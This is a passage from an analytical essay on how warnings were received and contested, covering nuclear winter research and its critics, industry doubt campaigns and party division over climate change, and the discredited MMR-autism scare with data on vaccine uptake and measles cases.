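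Some of his criticisms were sound. The TTAPS model had no geography, winds or nights, and he was right that the team had not published the data needed to check it. He also reported that Sagan's essay quoted a passage about mass extinction from a companion paper in Science, although the published version did not contain it. Other arguments were poor. He compared the model's assumptions to 40 coin tosses that must all come up heads, but an assumption can be somewhat wrong in either direction, and errors can cancel out. He also quoted Nature as saying that nuclear winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", but *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), which reproduces a later text of his, attributes the words to the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, writing in the journal.

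Seitz was open about his political worry that NATO governments would become too frightened of nuclear winter to threaten a nuclear response to the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe.

Edward Teller, who had defended bomb tests in the fallout dispute, was by now promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), which reprints an account by the National Security Archive, says that the TTAPS findings surprised Teller and that he wanted to refute or weaken them. Yet an internal study in August 1983 at Livermore, the weapons laboratory he had founded, had already found that a war could cut sunlight by at least 90% and cool continental areas by up to 30°C, in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Teller criticised the theory in Nature with help from Livermore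 staff, but he conceded there that nuclear winter "has not been excluded". The tobacco companies, by contrast, publicly denied what their chemists told them in private. Michael MacCracken, who co-wrote the Livermore study, continued to research the cooling and its uncertainties.

The George C. Marshall Institute, which the physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded in 1984 to defend SDI, had the plainest political purpose. Nuclear winter threatened the case for SDI because a shield that let through even a small share of Soviet warheads might not prevent the cooling. One of the institute's first projects was a campaign to stop public television stations from showing a documentary critical of SDI, according to *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, an online note that draws on the historian Jill Lepore. The institute cited a rule requiring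 broadcasters to give airtime to opposing views, and most stations dropped the film. The institute later turned to global warming.

Objections did not always follow political lines, however. George Rathjens, chairman of the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the paper "atrocious" but despaired of correcting the record, asking, "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" Sagan had thanked both men, and Teller, in his essay for discussions or comments on a draft. If other scientists felt as Dyson did, there was more disagreement among scientists than the public dispute in 1984 showed.

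The people raising the alarm had political aims too. In *Nuclear winter*, a study of the science and its politics, Martin (1988) argues that political interests seem to have influenced the choice of research, the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them.

Sorting the participants into intellectual and politicised sceptics therefore does not work very well, because Teller and Russell Seitz were plausibly both. Their arguments are easier to sort. The complaint that the model left out winds led to a better model, whoever made it, whereas the complaint that nuclear winter would weaken NATO had no bearing on how far temperatures would fall. The distinction is most useful for identifying cases where someone reused an honest doubt to support a different claim. For example, Thompson and Schneider had ruled out an apocalypse, and Seitz quoted them as if they had ruled out the cooling.

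### What governments did

Congress ordered the Pentagon to study the problem. The Pentagon's 1985 report accepted that climatic effects were possible and concluded that they strengthened existing policy, which already aimed to prevent nuclear war. Powell's synopsis of *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, Lawrence Badash's history of the science and politics (Badash, 2009), mentions the same official argument that building up arms would prevent the war and hence the winter.

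Officials took the idea more seriously than that response suggests. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 that used the phrase "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food supplies. In 1986 GAO, Congress's auditor, called the theory plausible but very uncertain in *Nuclear Winter*. The government paid for more research, but Scouras and colleagues could not establish that nuclear winter led it to change any weapon, target or strategy. A spokesman for the agency responsible for civil defence told the Los Angeles Times, in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, that the agency had not gone into the long-range implications.

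Some scientists credit the warning with helping to end the arms race, and there is some evidence for this. In February 1985 Reagan told the New York Times that volcanic eruptions had once caused a year without a summer, and suggested that a nuclear war could do far worse. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him. But Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, and he also used nuclear winter to argue for SDI. Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and in the 1980s he also had pressing economic reasons to cut military spending.

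Soviet officials had publicly treated nuclear winter as proven since before Gorbachev took power. American intelligence analysts doubted that this public position revealed much about Soviet policy. In their December 1984 report, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (available from The Black Vault), they wrote that the leaders' private views were unknown. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the warning had a significant effect on arms cuts. It may have reinforced what Reagan and Gorbachev already wanted.

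### Why attention faded

There is less evidence about the public. Fear of nuclear war was already high in 1983, with large protests in Europe and a growing American movement to freeze the arsenals, so polls about war cannot isolate the effect of Sagan's campaign. Publication counts are a rough measure of specialist interest. In the literature that Scouras and colleagues reviewed, they peaked soon after TTAPS and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987.

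Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. That explains why research nearly disappeared after 1993, but the decline had begun years earlier. Their other explanations better fit the earlier decline: the science was uncertain, the subject was politicised from the start, and nobody had offered a practical remedy. Consumers could give up spray cans to protect the ozone layer, and negotiators could ban atmospheric nuclear tests while still allowing underground ones. Sagan's remedy, however, required the superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons, and governments that depended on those weapons for deterrence would not consider it.

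Greater agreement among scientists did not bring back public attention. About 300 scientists took part in an international assessment in 1985, and a letter to the Christian Science Monitor, *Scientists on nuclear winter*, pointed out that researchers from American weapons laboratories had helped review it. By 1988, few people outside the field were reading about the subject. That year the United Nations accepted a report on it without dissent, according to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter*.

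### What later models found

In 1990, Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues revised their own work in *Climate and Smoke*. They now expected summer temperatures on land in northern mid-latitudes to fall by 10°C to 20°C on average. They had found less timber to burn than they first assumed, but they estimated that fires would produce five or six times as much soot from a given amount of fuel, and that rain would remove less of it. Because these revisions partly cancelled out, they described the overall changes as relatively minor. The New York Times headline was "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back".

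Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others applied modern climate models to a war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues give these results:

| Study | War | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Robock's group, 2007 | United States and Russia, 150 million tonnes of smoke | 7–8°C worldwide, lasting years |
| Robock's group, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25°C worldwide, lasting years |
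| Los Alamos laboratory, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| Livermore laboratory, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in earlier studies |

These are worldwide averages that include the oceans, whereas the 1983 figure of −20°C is a temperature on land. Comparing them directly, roughly as *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* does, exaggerates how far the estimates have fallen.

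The Los Alamos team used the same war and the same climate model as an earlier study that had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The results differed because the team expected less fuel to burn and no firestorm, so less soot reached the stratosphere in its simulation. Robock and his colleagues replied that the fire the Los Alamos team had modelled was not typical of a dense city under nuclear attack.

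Congress asked for a new assessment, but the resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models of its own. It judged that many older studies assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals would allow, and that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effect on harvests. The Academies urged researchers at the launch to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

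The 1975 panel's estimate was probably much too low for a large war, and the 1983 figure of −20°C was probably too cold, so any judgment of nuclear winter by its first numbers depends on which one is used. By 1986 newspaper readers could see that the famous figure had shrunk, but few could tell whether the remaining danger was trivial or enormous. The assumptions were a better guide than the headline temperature, because the 1983 result depended heavily on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. The National Academies still list both among the main unknowns.

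## Climate change since 1988: industry doubt and party division

Scientists could measure global warming as it happened, which they could not do with nuclear winter. Over about fifteen years the measurements persuaded almost all of them that people were causing it. American voters' views changed much less, and supporters of the two main parties, who had held similar views at first, came to disagree widely.

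### Hansen's testimony

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, warned Congress about climate change in 1987 but received little coverage. He testified again in the summer of 1988, during a severe drought. Tim Wirth, the senator who organised the hearing, later said he had scheduled it for a time when Washington is usually very hot, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

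On 23 June, Hansen (1988) testified in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He concluded that he could attribute this warming "with a high degree of confidence" to the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat, and that the effect was already large enough to make summer heatwaves more likely.

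Hansen's 99% figure, the one people remember, was only about whether the warming was due to chance. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C compared with the average for 1950 to 1980, and he put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1%. He based his separate argument about the cause on the match between the observed warming and his computer models, and he said that the detailed pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge". He also said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. A news report reprinted by the Press Herald applied the figure to the cause instead, telling readers there was only a 1% chance that Hansen was wrong to blame man-made gases.

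Hansen was still bolder than most of his colleagues. *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate* (Shabecoff, 1988), in the New York Times, noted that scientists had until then been cautious about naming the cause of the warming. A year later, the journal Science ran an article headed "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess the research, was cautious at first. In its 1990 report, the panel was certain that rising emissions would warm the earth, but it thought the warming so far might be largely natural and did not expect scientists to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 it concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of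 the warming of the previous 50 years.

Scientists came to agree on the cause of global warming between about 1995 and 2001. The claim that nobody had yet detected man-made warming was consistent with the IPCC's position in 1990, but by 2005 it contradicted nearly everyone in the field. In a 2004 study in *Science*, described in *Media Influences*, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 and found none that explicitly rejected the consensus. About a quarter took no position, so the study is better evidence that dissent was rare than that everyone agreed. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) lists later studies that put agreement among relevant experts at about 97%. Hansen was right about the cause, but his colleagues had good reason to wait for more data before saying so.

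### The companies' campaign

The National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, within a year of Hansen's testimony. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the coalition to alarm at the testimony and at the binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. It grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Oil companies belonged to it, but electricity, coal, steel and railway interests made up nearly half the membership. The coalition told Congress that the science was too uncertain to act on, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that any agreement had to include developing countries.

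The first argument had some truth in it at the time, because scientists were unsure of the cause of warming in 1989. Testimony published by the Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and a 1991 plan by coal and electricity companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Both were still politicised scepticism in Baum's sense, because the companies chose their message to protect their business.

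That defence became much weaker at the end of 1995. In the month the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate, the coalition's own scientists told it that virtually all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false, according to Brulle. Their draft called the science of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "well established", though "potential" left open how much warming to expect. The coalition still kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory emissions cuts.

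The coalition also joined an attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC chapter on detecting human influence on the climate. Critics accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Frederick Seitz made the accusation in the Wall Street Journal. He was a founder of the Marshall Institute, which had defended Reagan's missile shield against the nuclear winter argument. The IPCC's chairman rebutted the accusation, and governments endorsed the report. One IPCC official called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective".

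The coalition had more success with its other two arguments. In July 1997, after heavy lobbying, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That autumn the coalition and its allies launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty requiring rich countries to cut their emissions. The advertisements warned about petrol prices and used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". President Clinton's negotiators agreed to the treaty that December and his government signed it in November 1998, but he never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, partly because of the coalition's input, according to notes for a White House meeting with the group.

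A group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, made the plainest statement of the aim to create doubt. Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* lists Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several conservative organisations among those who drafted the group's plan. The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* defined victory partly as when "average citizens" recognise uncertainties in climate science, and proposed polling the public before and during the campaign to measure progress. The plan leaked in April 1998, and a speaker in the Congressional Record (1998) soon criticised the companies for planning to spend millions on it.

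The leak is strong evidence of intention but provides little evidence of results. The coalition and its advertising partners tried to raise money for another campaign that year, but most member companies saw no need to pay because they already expected the Senate to block the treaty.

In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz recommended a similar message to Republican politicians. He wrote that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled, and advised making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He also warned that the scientific debate was closing against his side. In 2019 Luntz told Senate Democrats that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

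In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the warming projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened, and found that 63% to 83% were accurate. The average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Yet in 1997 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil denies having misled the public. Its scientists had published some of these projections in journals, which makes Raymond's claim harder to excuse and also makes the case different from the secret animal tests that American Tobacco paid for in 1953.

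### How newspapers covered the cause

Reporters often quote both sides of a dispute, partly because they lack the time or knowledge to judge it. False balance is news coverage that gives two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion does not. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for false balance in four leading American papers for *Balance as bias*: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002 and read a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming. They classed a story as balanced if it gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural explanations.

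McAllister and colleagues did a similar count for 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They read 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019, and 2,662 of them dealt with the cause of climate change.

| How the article treated the cause | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave human activity more weight, or alone | 41% | 90% |
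| Balanced | 53% | 6% |
| Gave more weight to doubt | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the second study added four countries, dropped two of the American papers and included letters and opinion articles. But the fall in balanced coverage is too large for those changes to explain easily.

The 53% figure is weaker evidence of misleading coverage in the early years than in the later ones. Boykoff and Boykoff compared press coverage with a scientific consensus that they treated as consistent throughout, and found a significant gap in every year from 1990. But in 1990 the IPCC itself thought the warming so far might be largely natural. A reporter who gave human and natural causes equal space in 1991 was not obviously misrepresenting the science. The same story would have been misleading in 2001, and the gap was still significant in 2001 and 2002.

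Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a problem but objects to the study's comparison of policy coverage with a supposed scientific consensus for mandatory and immediate action. Climate scientists can show that emissions cause warming, but whether governments should require cuts or encourage them also depends on costs and values, on which scientists have no special authority. Studies that mix the two questions will count an opponent of the Kyoto Protocol as someone who doubts the science.

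### Did the campaign change public opinion?

Many people think fossil fuel companies helped create public doubt about climate change. Klepper (2022), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that a sizeable number of Americans dismissed the scientific consensus partly because these companies had spent decades obscuring the facts. The best-known version of this argument is the 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the methods back to the tobacco companies. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) summarises the book's account of how a few anti-socialist physicists won a large audience with support from think tanks and conservative media. It adds that 91 organisations opposing climate action had a combined income of just over $900 million a year in the early 2000s,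 though they also worked on many other causes.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found fewer of the campaign's messages in American news than this account would suggest. *Unbalanced*, their Breakthrough Institute essay summarising the research, reports that people and groups who denied the science appeared in no more than a quarter of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. The share of stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% during the Kyoto debate in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Republicans' doubts grew over much of the same period, the opposite of what one would expect if such coverage were causing them.

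Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate stories around the time of Kyoto and in more than half by 2014, and most of those quoted were Democrats. After the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, the former Democratic vice president Al Gore featured in nearly one in five newspaper stories on climate, and in more than half of those on Fox News in 2007. At least 90% of Democrats' messages supported climate science or action on emissions. Republicans spoke less often and less clearly, and under 20% of their messages during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science.

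Merkley and Stecula therefore attribute much of the division to party cues, signals from political leaders that their supporters use to decide what to think. People can also react against cues from leaders they dislike. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism and found that it followed the volume of party messages in the news, especially Democratic ones. In an experiment from the same paper with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical of it.

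The poll analysis can show that Democratic messages came before Republican scepticism, but something else may have driven both. The experiment avoids that problem by randomly assigning who saw which message. It shows that such a message can cause a backlash among survey respondents, but not how long the backlash lasts or how much of the historical change it explains. The news counts are also incomplete because they include Fox News and the Wall Street Journal but not talk radio.

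Party cues are also hard to treat as a rival explanation to manufactured doubt, because the industry campaign may have shaped those cues. In 1995 the Global Climate Coalition's public relations firm proposed concentrating on key members of Congress and recruiting business leaders in their districts. If a campaign persuades Republican politicians, who then persuade their voters, researchers who study the news will attribute the voters' views to the politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders.

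Robert Brulle's work also supports both explanations. His review of the organised opposition concluded that it had changed how Americans saw climate change and what politicians did about it (Brulle, 2020). Yet in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) found that politicians' signals and the economy had the largest effects on public concern. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern for 2002 to 2010 and compared it with possible influences. News coverage mattered, but largely reflected the same political and economic forces. Scientific information reaching the public had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

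Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 points, which is not many for separating influences that often changed together. The results also depended on whether the model included the previous quarter's level of concern, which resembles the current quarter's. When the team included it, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They cite methodological work arguing that this step can hide real effects. Their argument is reasonable, but the ranking of causes is less secure than the abstract suggests.

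Evidence from Europe also suggests that the economy matters. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found in 2012 that belief in climate change and concern about it had dropped in both Europe and America during the recession that began in 2008, and they attributed most of the American drop to economic insecurity. People worried about losing their jobs may think less about a slow problem, or may be more willing to doubt one that seems expensive to solve. Economic insecurity can explain a fall over two or three years, but not why the parties kept moving apart when unemployment came down again.

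Other comparisons point to political leadership as the main cause of the division. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that American conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should have had the same relationship to both views.

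Industry probably helped divide leaders over climate change. Stecuła and colleagues report that left and right disagree more about it in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, than in other countries. In Germany, the mainstream parties all accepted the science for a long time. These countries differ in many other ways, but a theory based only on backlash against Democrats would not predict this pattern. The most plausible reading is that the companies influenced politicians and laws more than they persuaded voters directly, and that voters then learned their party's position from politicians.

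### Concern, priority and the party gap

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. That year, 35% said they worried "a great deal". According to The Journalist's Resource, the share was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010. In 2017 it reached 45%. Concern recovered after each fall, so it has not followed the last stage of Downs's cycle, but it also did not rise steadily as scientists became more certain.

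Most Americans accept that climate change is real, and did so when balanced coverage was at its height, as an earlier Inkstain post pointed out. But they rank it low as a priority. When the Pew Research Center asked in January 2009 which of 20 issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress, global warming came last, at 30%. In 2023 climate change came 17th of 21, at 37%. Politicians who ignored it could still expect most voters to judge them on other issues.

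The party gap opened in two stages. Before the Kyoto debate of autumn 1997, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about global warming. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed people before and after the debate and found that strong supporters of the two parties had moved apart, while national opinion had hardly changed. In 2000, the share of people who worried a great deal about global warming was still only 14 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. By 2017 the gap was 49 points. In 2023, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans gave priority to climate change.

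By the mid-2000s, the party divide over climate change was widest among highly educated people, who tend to know best what their party thinks. More information therefore did not bring the two sides together, although experiments on telling people that scientists agree complicate this conclusion.

### When environmentalism belonged to both parties

Prominent Republicans had supported environmental and climate policy, so the party division was not inevitable. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 without a vote against it. George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions, and he supported a similar policy when he ran for president in 2008.

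Stecuła and colleagues see signs that people learn their position on climate change from their party more than they derive it from their principles. Ideology is one explanation for the change, since conservatives tend to distrust regulation and most proposals to cut emissions involve a good deal of it. But Republicans held the same general views about government in the 1970s, and they are less likely than Democrats to support a carbon tax, which is about the most market-friendly remedy available.

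It would help campaigners to recruit spokespeople from both parties before the public associates the issue with one of them, but Gore's case shows why this is hard. His film probably contributed to the rise in concern by 2007, and no Republican of similar standing was offering to do the same. A campaign that waited for one might have drawn little attention. But relying on Gore meant that many Republicans learned about the science mainly through a man they had voted against. His association with the science may also have provoked opposition abroad, since one of the earliest attacks on climate science in the Brazilian press, in May 2007, was an article about his film.

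Republican leaders who broke with their party on climate change could influence their voters, but often suffered politically for it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010. His vote for the 2008 bank rescue also hurt him, so it is unclear how much the carbon tax contributed to his defeat, but other Republicans could easily see it as a warning.

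In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins argue that education alone is unlikely to sustain support when powerful economic interests are on the other side, and that campaigners need a political strategy and active supporters. This fits their finding that scientific information had little effect. But mobilising one party's supporters may strengthen the signal that drives away the other party's supporters. Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that Brulle expected opinion to stay divided as long as leaders sent conflicting messages.

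Another approach is to keep public interest in a technical risk low and let officials handle it quietly. The Montreal Protocol's technical reviews worked partly this way, but only after public alarm had produced a law. The companies involved also stood to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas oil and coal companies had no such substitute to sell.

A party can pass a climate law alone. In 2022, Democrats in Congress approved large tax credits for clean energy without a single Republican vote. Three years later, a Republican Congress cut back most of those credits.

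## The MMR vaccine scare, 1998–2010: an alarm that was wrong

In 1998 a British doctor wrongly suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might cause autism. British children had been receiving it routinely since 1988. This time the dissenting minority was raising the alarm, and almost everyone else in the field was trying to reassure the public.

### The paper and the press conference

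The scare began with a paper in The Lancet, a leading medical journal. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described 12 children seen at the Royal Free Hospital in London. All had bowel complaints and had lost skills such as speech. In eight cases the parents or a doctor linked the change to MMR, and the first symptoms had appeared an average of 6.3 days after the injection.

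The researchers compared some of the children's urine and tissue samples with those of other children. But they had no comparison group to show whether autism is more common among vaccinated children, which was the question that came to matter. Without one, coincidence could easily explain the timing. Children get MMR early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose the vaccine is harmless and one child in 1,000 shows the first signs at a random point in that year. About 600,000 children were born in England each year and roughly nine in ten had the vaccine, so about 20 a year would show the first signs within two weeks of it. By 1998 there would have been around 200 such children, and a hospital known for its interest in the subject could expect to see some of them.

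The paper itself was fairly cautious. Wakefield and colleagues wrote that they "did not prove an association" between the vaccine and the condition they described. The Lancet printed a critical commentary by two American vaccine specialists alongside the paper (Fitzpatrick, *MMR and Autism*, 2004).

Andrew Wakefield, the lead researcher, went further at the hospital's press conference, saying it would be safer to give children the three vaccines separately. His co-authors did not support this proposal, and the paper offered no evidence for it. One of the 12 children in the paper had received a measles-only vaccine at 15 months, and his development had slowed afterwards. The hospital's medical school also supplied broadcasters with a 20-minute video, according to the journalist Brian Deer.

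In 2004 Deer reported in the Sunday Times that Wakefield had been working for a solicitor who was preparing a lawsuit against MMR's manufacturers. The Legal Aid Board, which used public money to pay for litigation, had provided £55,000 for his research, and some of the 12 children were involved in the case. The paper's acknowledgements named only a hospital trust and a children's charity. Unlike the tobacco companies, which had paid for research to cast doubt on a danger, these lawyers hoped the research they paid for would establish one. In both cases the public learned about the money years later.

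Ten of the 13 authors withdrew the suggestion of a link soon after Deer's report. In February 2010, after the General Medical Council had ruled on Wakefield's conduct, The Lancet (2010) retracted the whole paper. The journal's editors said the paper had falsely claimed that the children were "consecutively referred" and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. The council struck Wakefield off the medical register that May. In 2011 the British Medical Journal published Deer's comparison of the paper with the children's medical records and called the research fraudulent, which Wakefield denies.

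### What larger studies found

Other researchers had answered the scientific question long before the retraction. Wakefield and colleagues had themselves written that if MMR caused the condition, cases might be expected to rise after the vaccine arrived in 1988. In 1999 Brent Taylor and colleagues tested this by examining the records of 498 autistic children in the London area. Diagnoses had risen steadily, with no jump among children born around the time the vaccine arrived.

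In 2002, a Danish team led by Kreesten Madsen published a study with the comparison group that the original paper lacked. It covered 537,303 children, nearly all those born in Denmark between 1991 and 1998, about 82% of whom had received MMR. After adjusting for other differences, the team found that the vaccinated children's risk of autism was 0.92 times that of the unvaccinated. The margin of error ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so even a modest increase in risk was unlikely.

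People who still suspected the vaccine could reply that an average might hide harm to a few susceptible children. A later Danish study of 657,461 children looked separately at those with autistic siblings or other risk factors and found no increase in autism among them either.

### How reporters made scientists look divided

British coverage peaked in early 2002, more than two years after Taylor's study. *Towards a better map*, a study by Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers for the Economic and Social Research Council, counted 561 stories on MMR over seven and a half months of that year. More than half appeared in one month, around the time of a BBC Panorama programme about Wakefield's newer research.

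More than two-thirds of the stories mentioned a possible link with autism or bowel disease, but only a quarter mentioned the research behind the claim. Half of television reports and just under a third of broadsheet reports mentioned the evidence that the vaccine was safe. Because nearly all medical experts thought it was safe, reporters often balanced their stories by setting an expert against a worried parent. Parents who described a child's sudden decline were sympathetic and easy to understand, while officials had only general statements about populations. Parents who opposed MMR outnumbered those in favour by more than five to one in the coverage.

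Prime Minister Tony Blair refused, on grounds of privacy, to say whether his young son Leo had had the MMR vaccine. About a third of all the MMR stories mentioned this. In the early 1990s, ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, before scientists linked "mad cow disease" to a fatal brain disease in humans. Many people remembered this and saw Leo's vaccination as a test of whether the government believed its own advice. Leo's mother confirmed years later that he had been vaccinated.

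Hargreaves and colleagues also surveyed the public twice. In April 2002, 39% thought there was equal evidence on both sides, and by October 53% did. Another 20% in October believed that most research supported Wakefield, so at most 27% knew that most of it contradicted him. The surveys asked about evidence rather than experts' opinions, but few people had read any studies, so most people probably judged by who seemed to be arguing. The coverage had peaked before the first survey, and by October people may have forgotten the details and remembered only that there was a dispute.

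Some reporters explained how lopsided the dispute was. One BBC report contrasted a "vast array of medical experts" with Wakefield and a minority of parents. But Hargreaves and colleagues think viewers still mainly heard that there were two sides. spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008) quotes Tammy Boyce, who wrote a book on the coverage, as arguing that an objective account "would not have been balanced". False balance made a safe vaccine look dangerous, whereas in American coverage of global warming it had cast doubt on a real danger.

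### Vaccination rates and measles

The government never withdrew MMR and refused to offer separate vaccines on the National Health Service, so the alarm had its effect through parents' decisions. Figures given to Parliament and printed in Hansard show that uptake slipped after 1998 and then fell faster. It reached its lowest point, 79.9%, in 2003–04, according to *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013). Most of the children counted that year had been due for the vaccine in roughly the year after the Panorama programme. The UK Health Security Agency's *Confirmed cases of measles, mumps and rubella in England and Wales* shows that measles cases rose later.

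| Year to March | Had MMR by second birthday, England | Confirmed measles cases, England and Wales, in the first calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 91.5% | 112 |
| 1997–98 | 90.8% | 177 |
| 1998–99 | 88.3% | 56 |
| 1999–2000 | 87.6% | 92 |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% | 100 |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% | 70 |
| 2002–03 | 81.8% | 320 |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | 440 |
| 2004–05 | 81% | 193 |
| 2007–08 | 85% | 934 |
| 2012–13 | 92.3% | 2,032 |

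If uptake had stayed at its 1997–98 level for the next six years, about 200,000 more children in England would have had the vaccine by their second birthday. Some of these children had it later, or their parents paid for separate injections. But even in the worst year, when many people thought the evidence was evenly split, about four-fifths of parents had their children vaccinated on time.

Of the years in the table, 2012 had the most measles cases, although uptake among toddlers was by then the highest on record. *Evaluating the impact of national and regional measles catch-up activity* attributes the 2012 outbreak to low uptake in the early 2000s. Children who remained unvaccinated were still vulnerable after newspaper coverage had faded, and the largest age group among the English cases was children aged 10 to 14, who had been due for MMR when uptake was low.

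Deaths from the scare are harder to count. The agency's *Measles* data page lists ten deaths since 2000 in England and Wales that the vaccination programme could have prevented, but some of these people may have caught measles decades before the scare. England had 2,911 cases in 2024, about 1,000 more than in 2012, and well over half were in children under ten, who were born years after the retraction. Uptake has also fallen again, to 87.9% in 2025–26, according to Health Protection Report's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026). Uptake is lowest in London and in poorer areas, which suggests that it depends on access to doctors as well as on parents' beliefs.

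### How common are false alarms?

People who oppose acting on uncertain warnings often say that most such warnings turn out to be wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to check this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had described as regulation of a minor or nonexistent risk. Most of the list came from a few books by critics of regulation.

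They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and then at the research itself.

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
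| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR and autism |
| The critic had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

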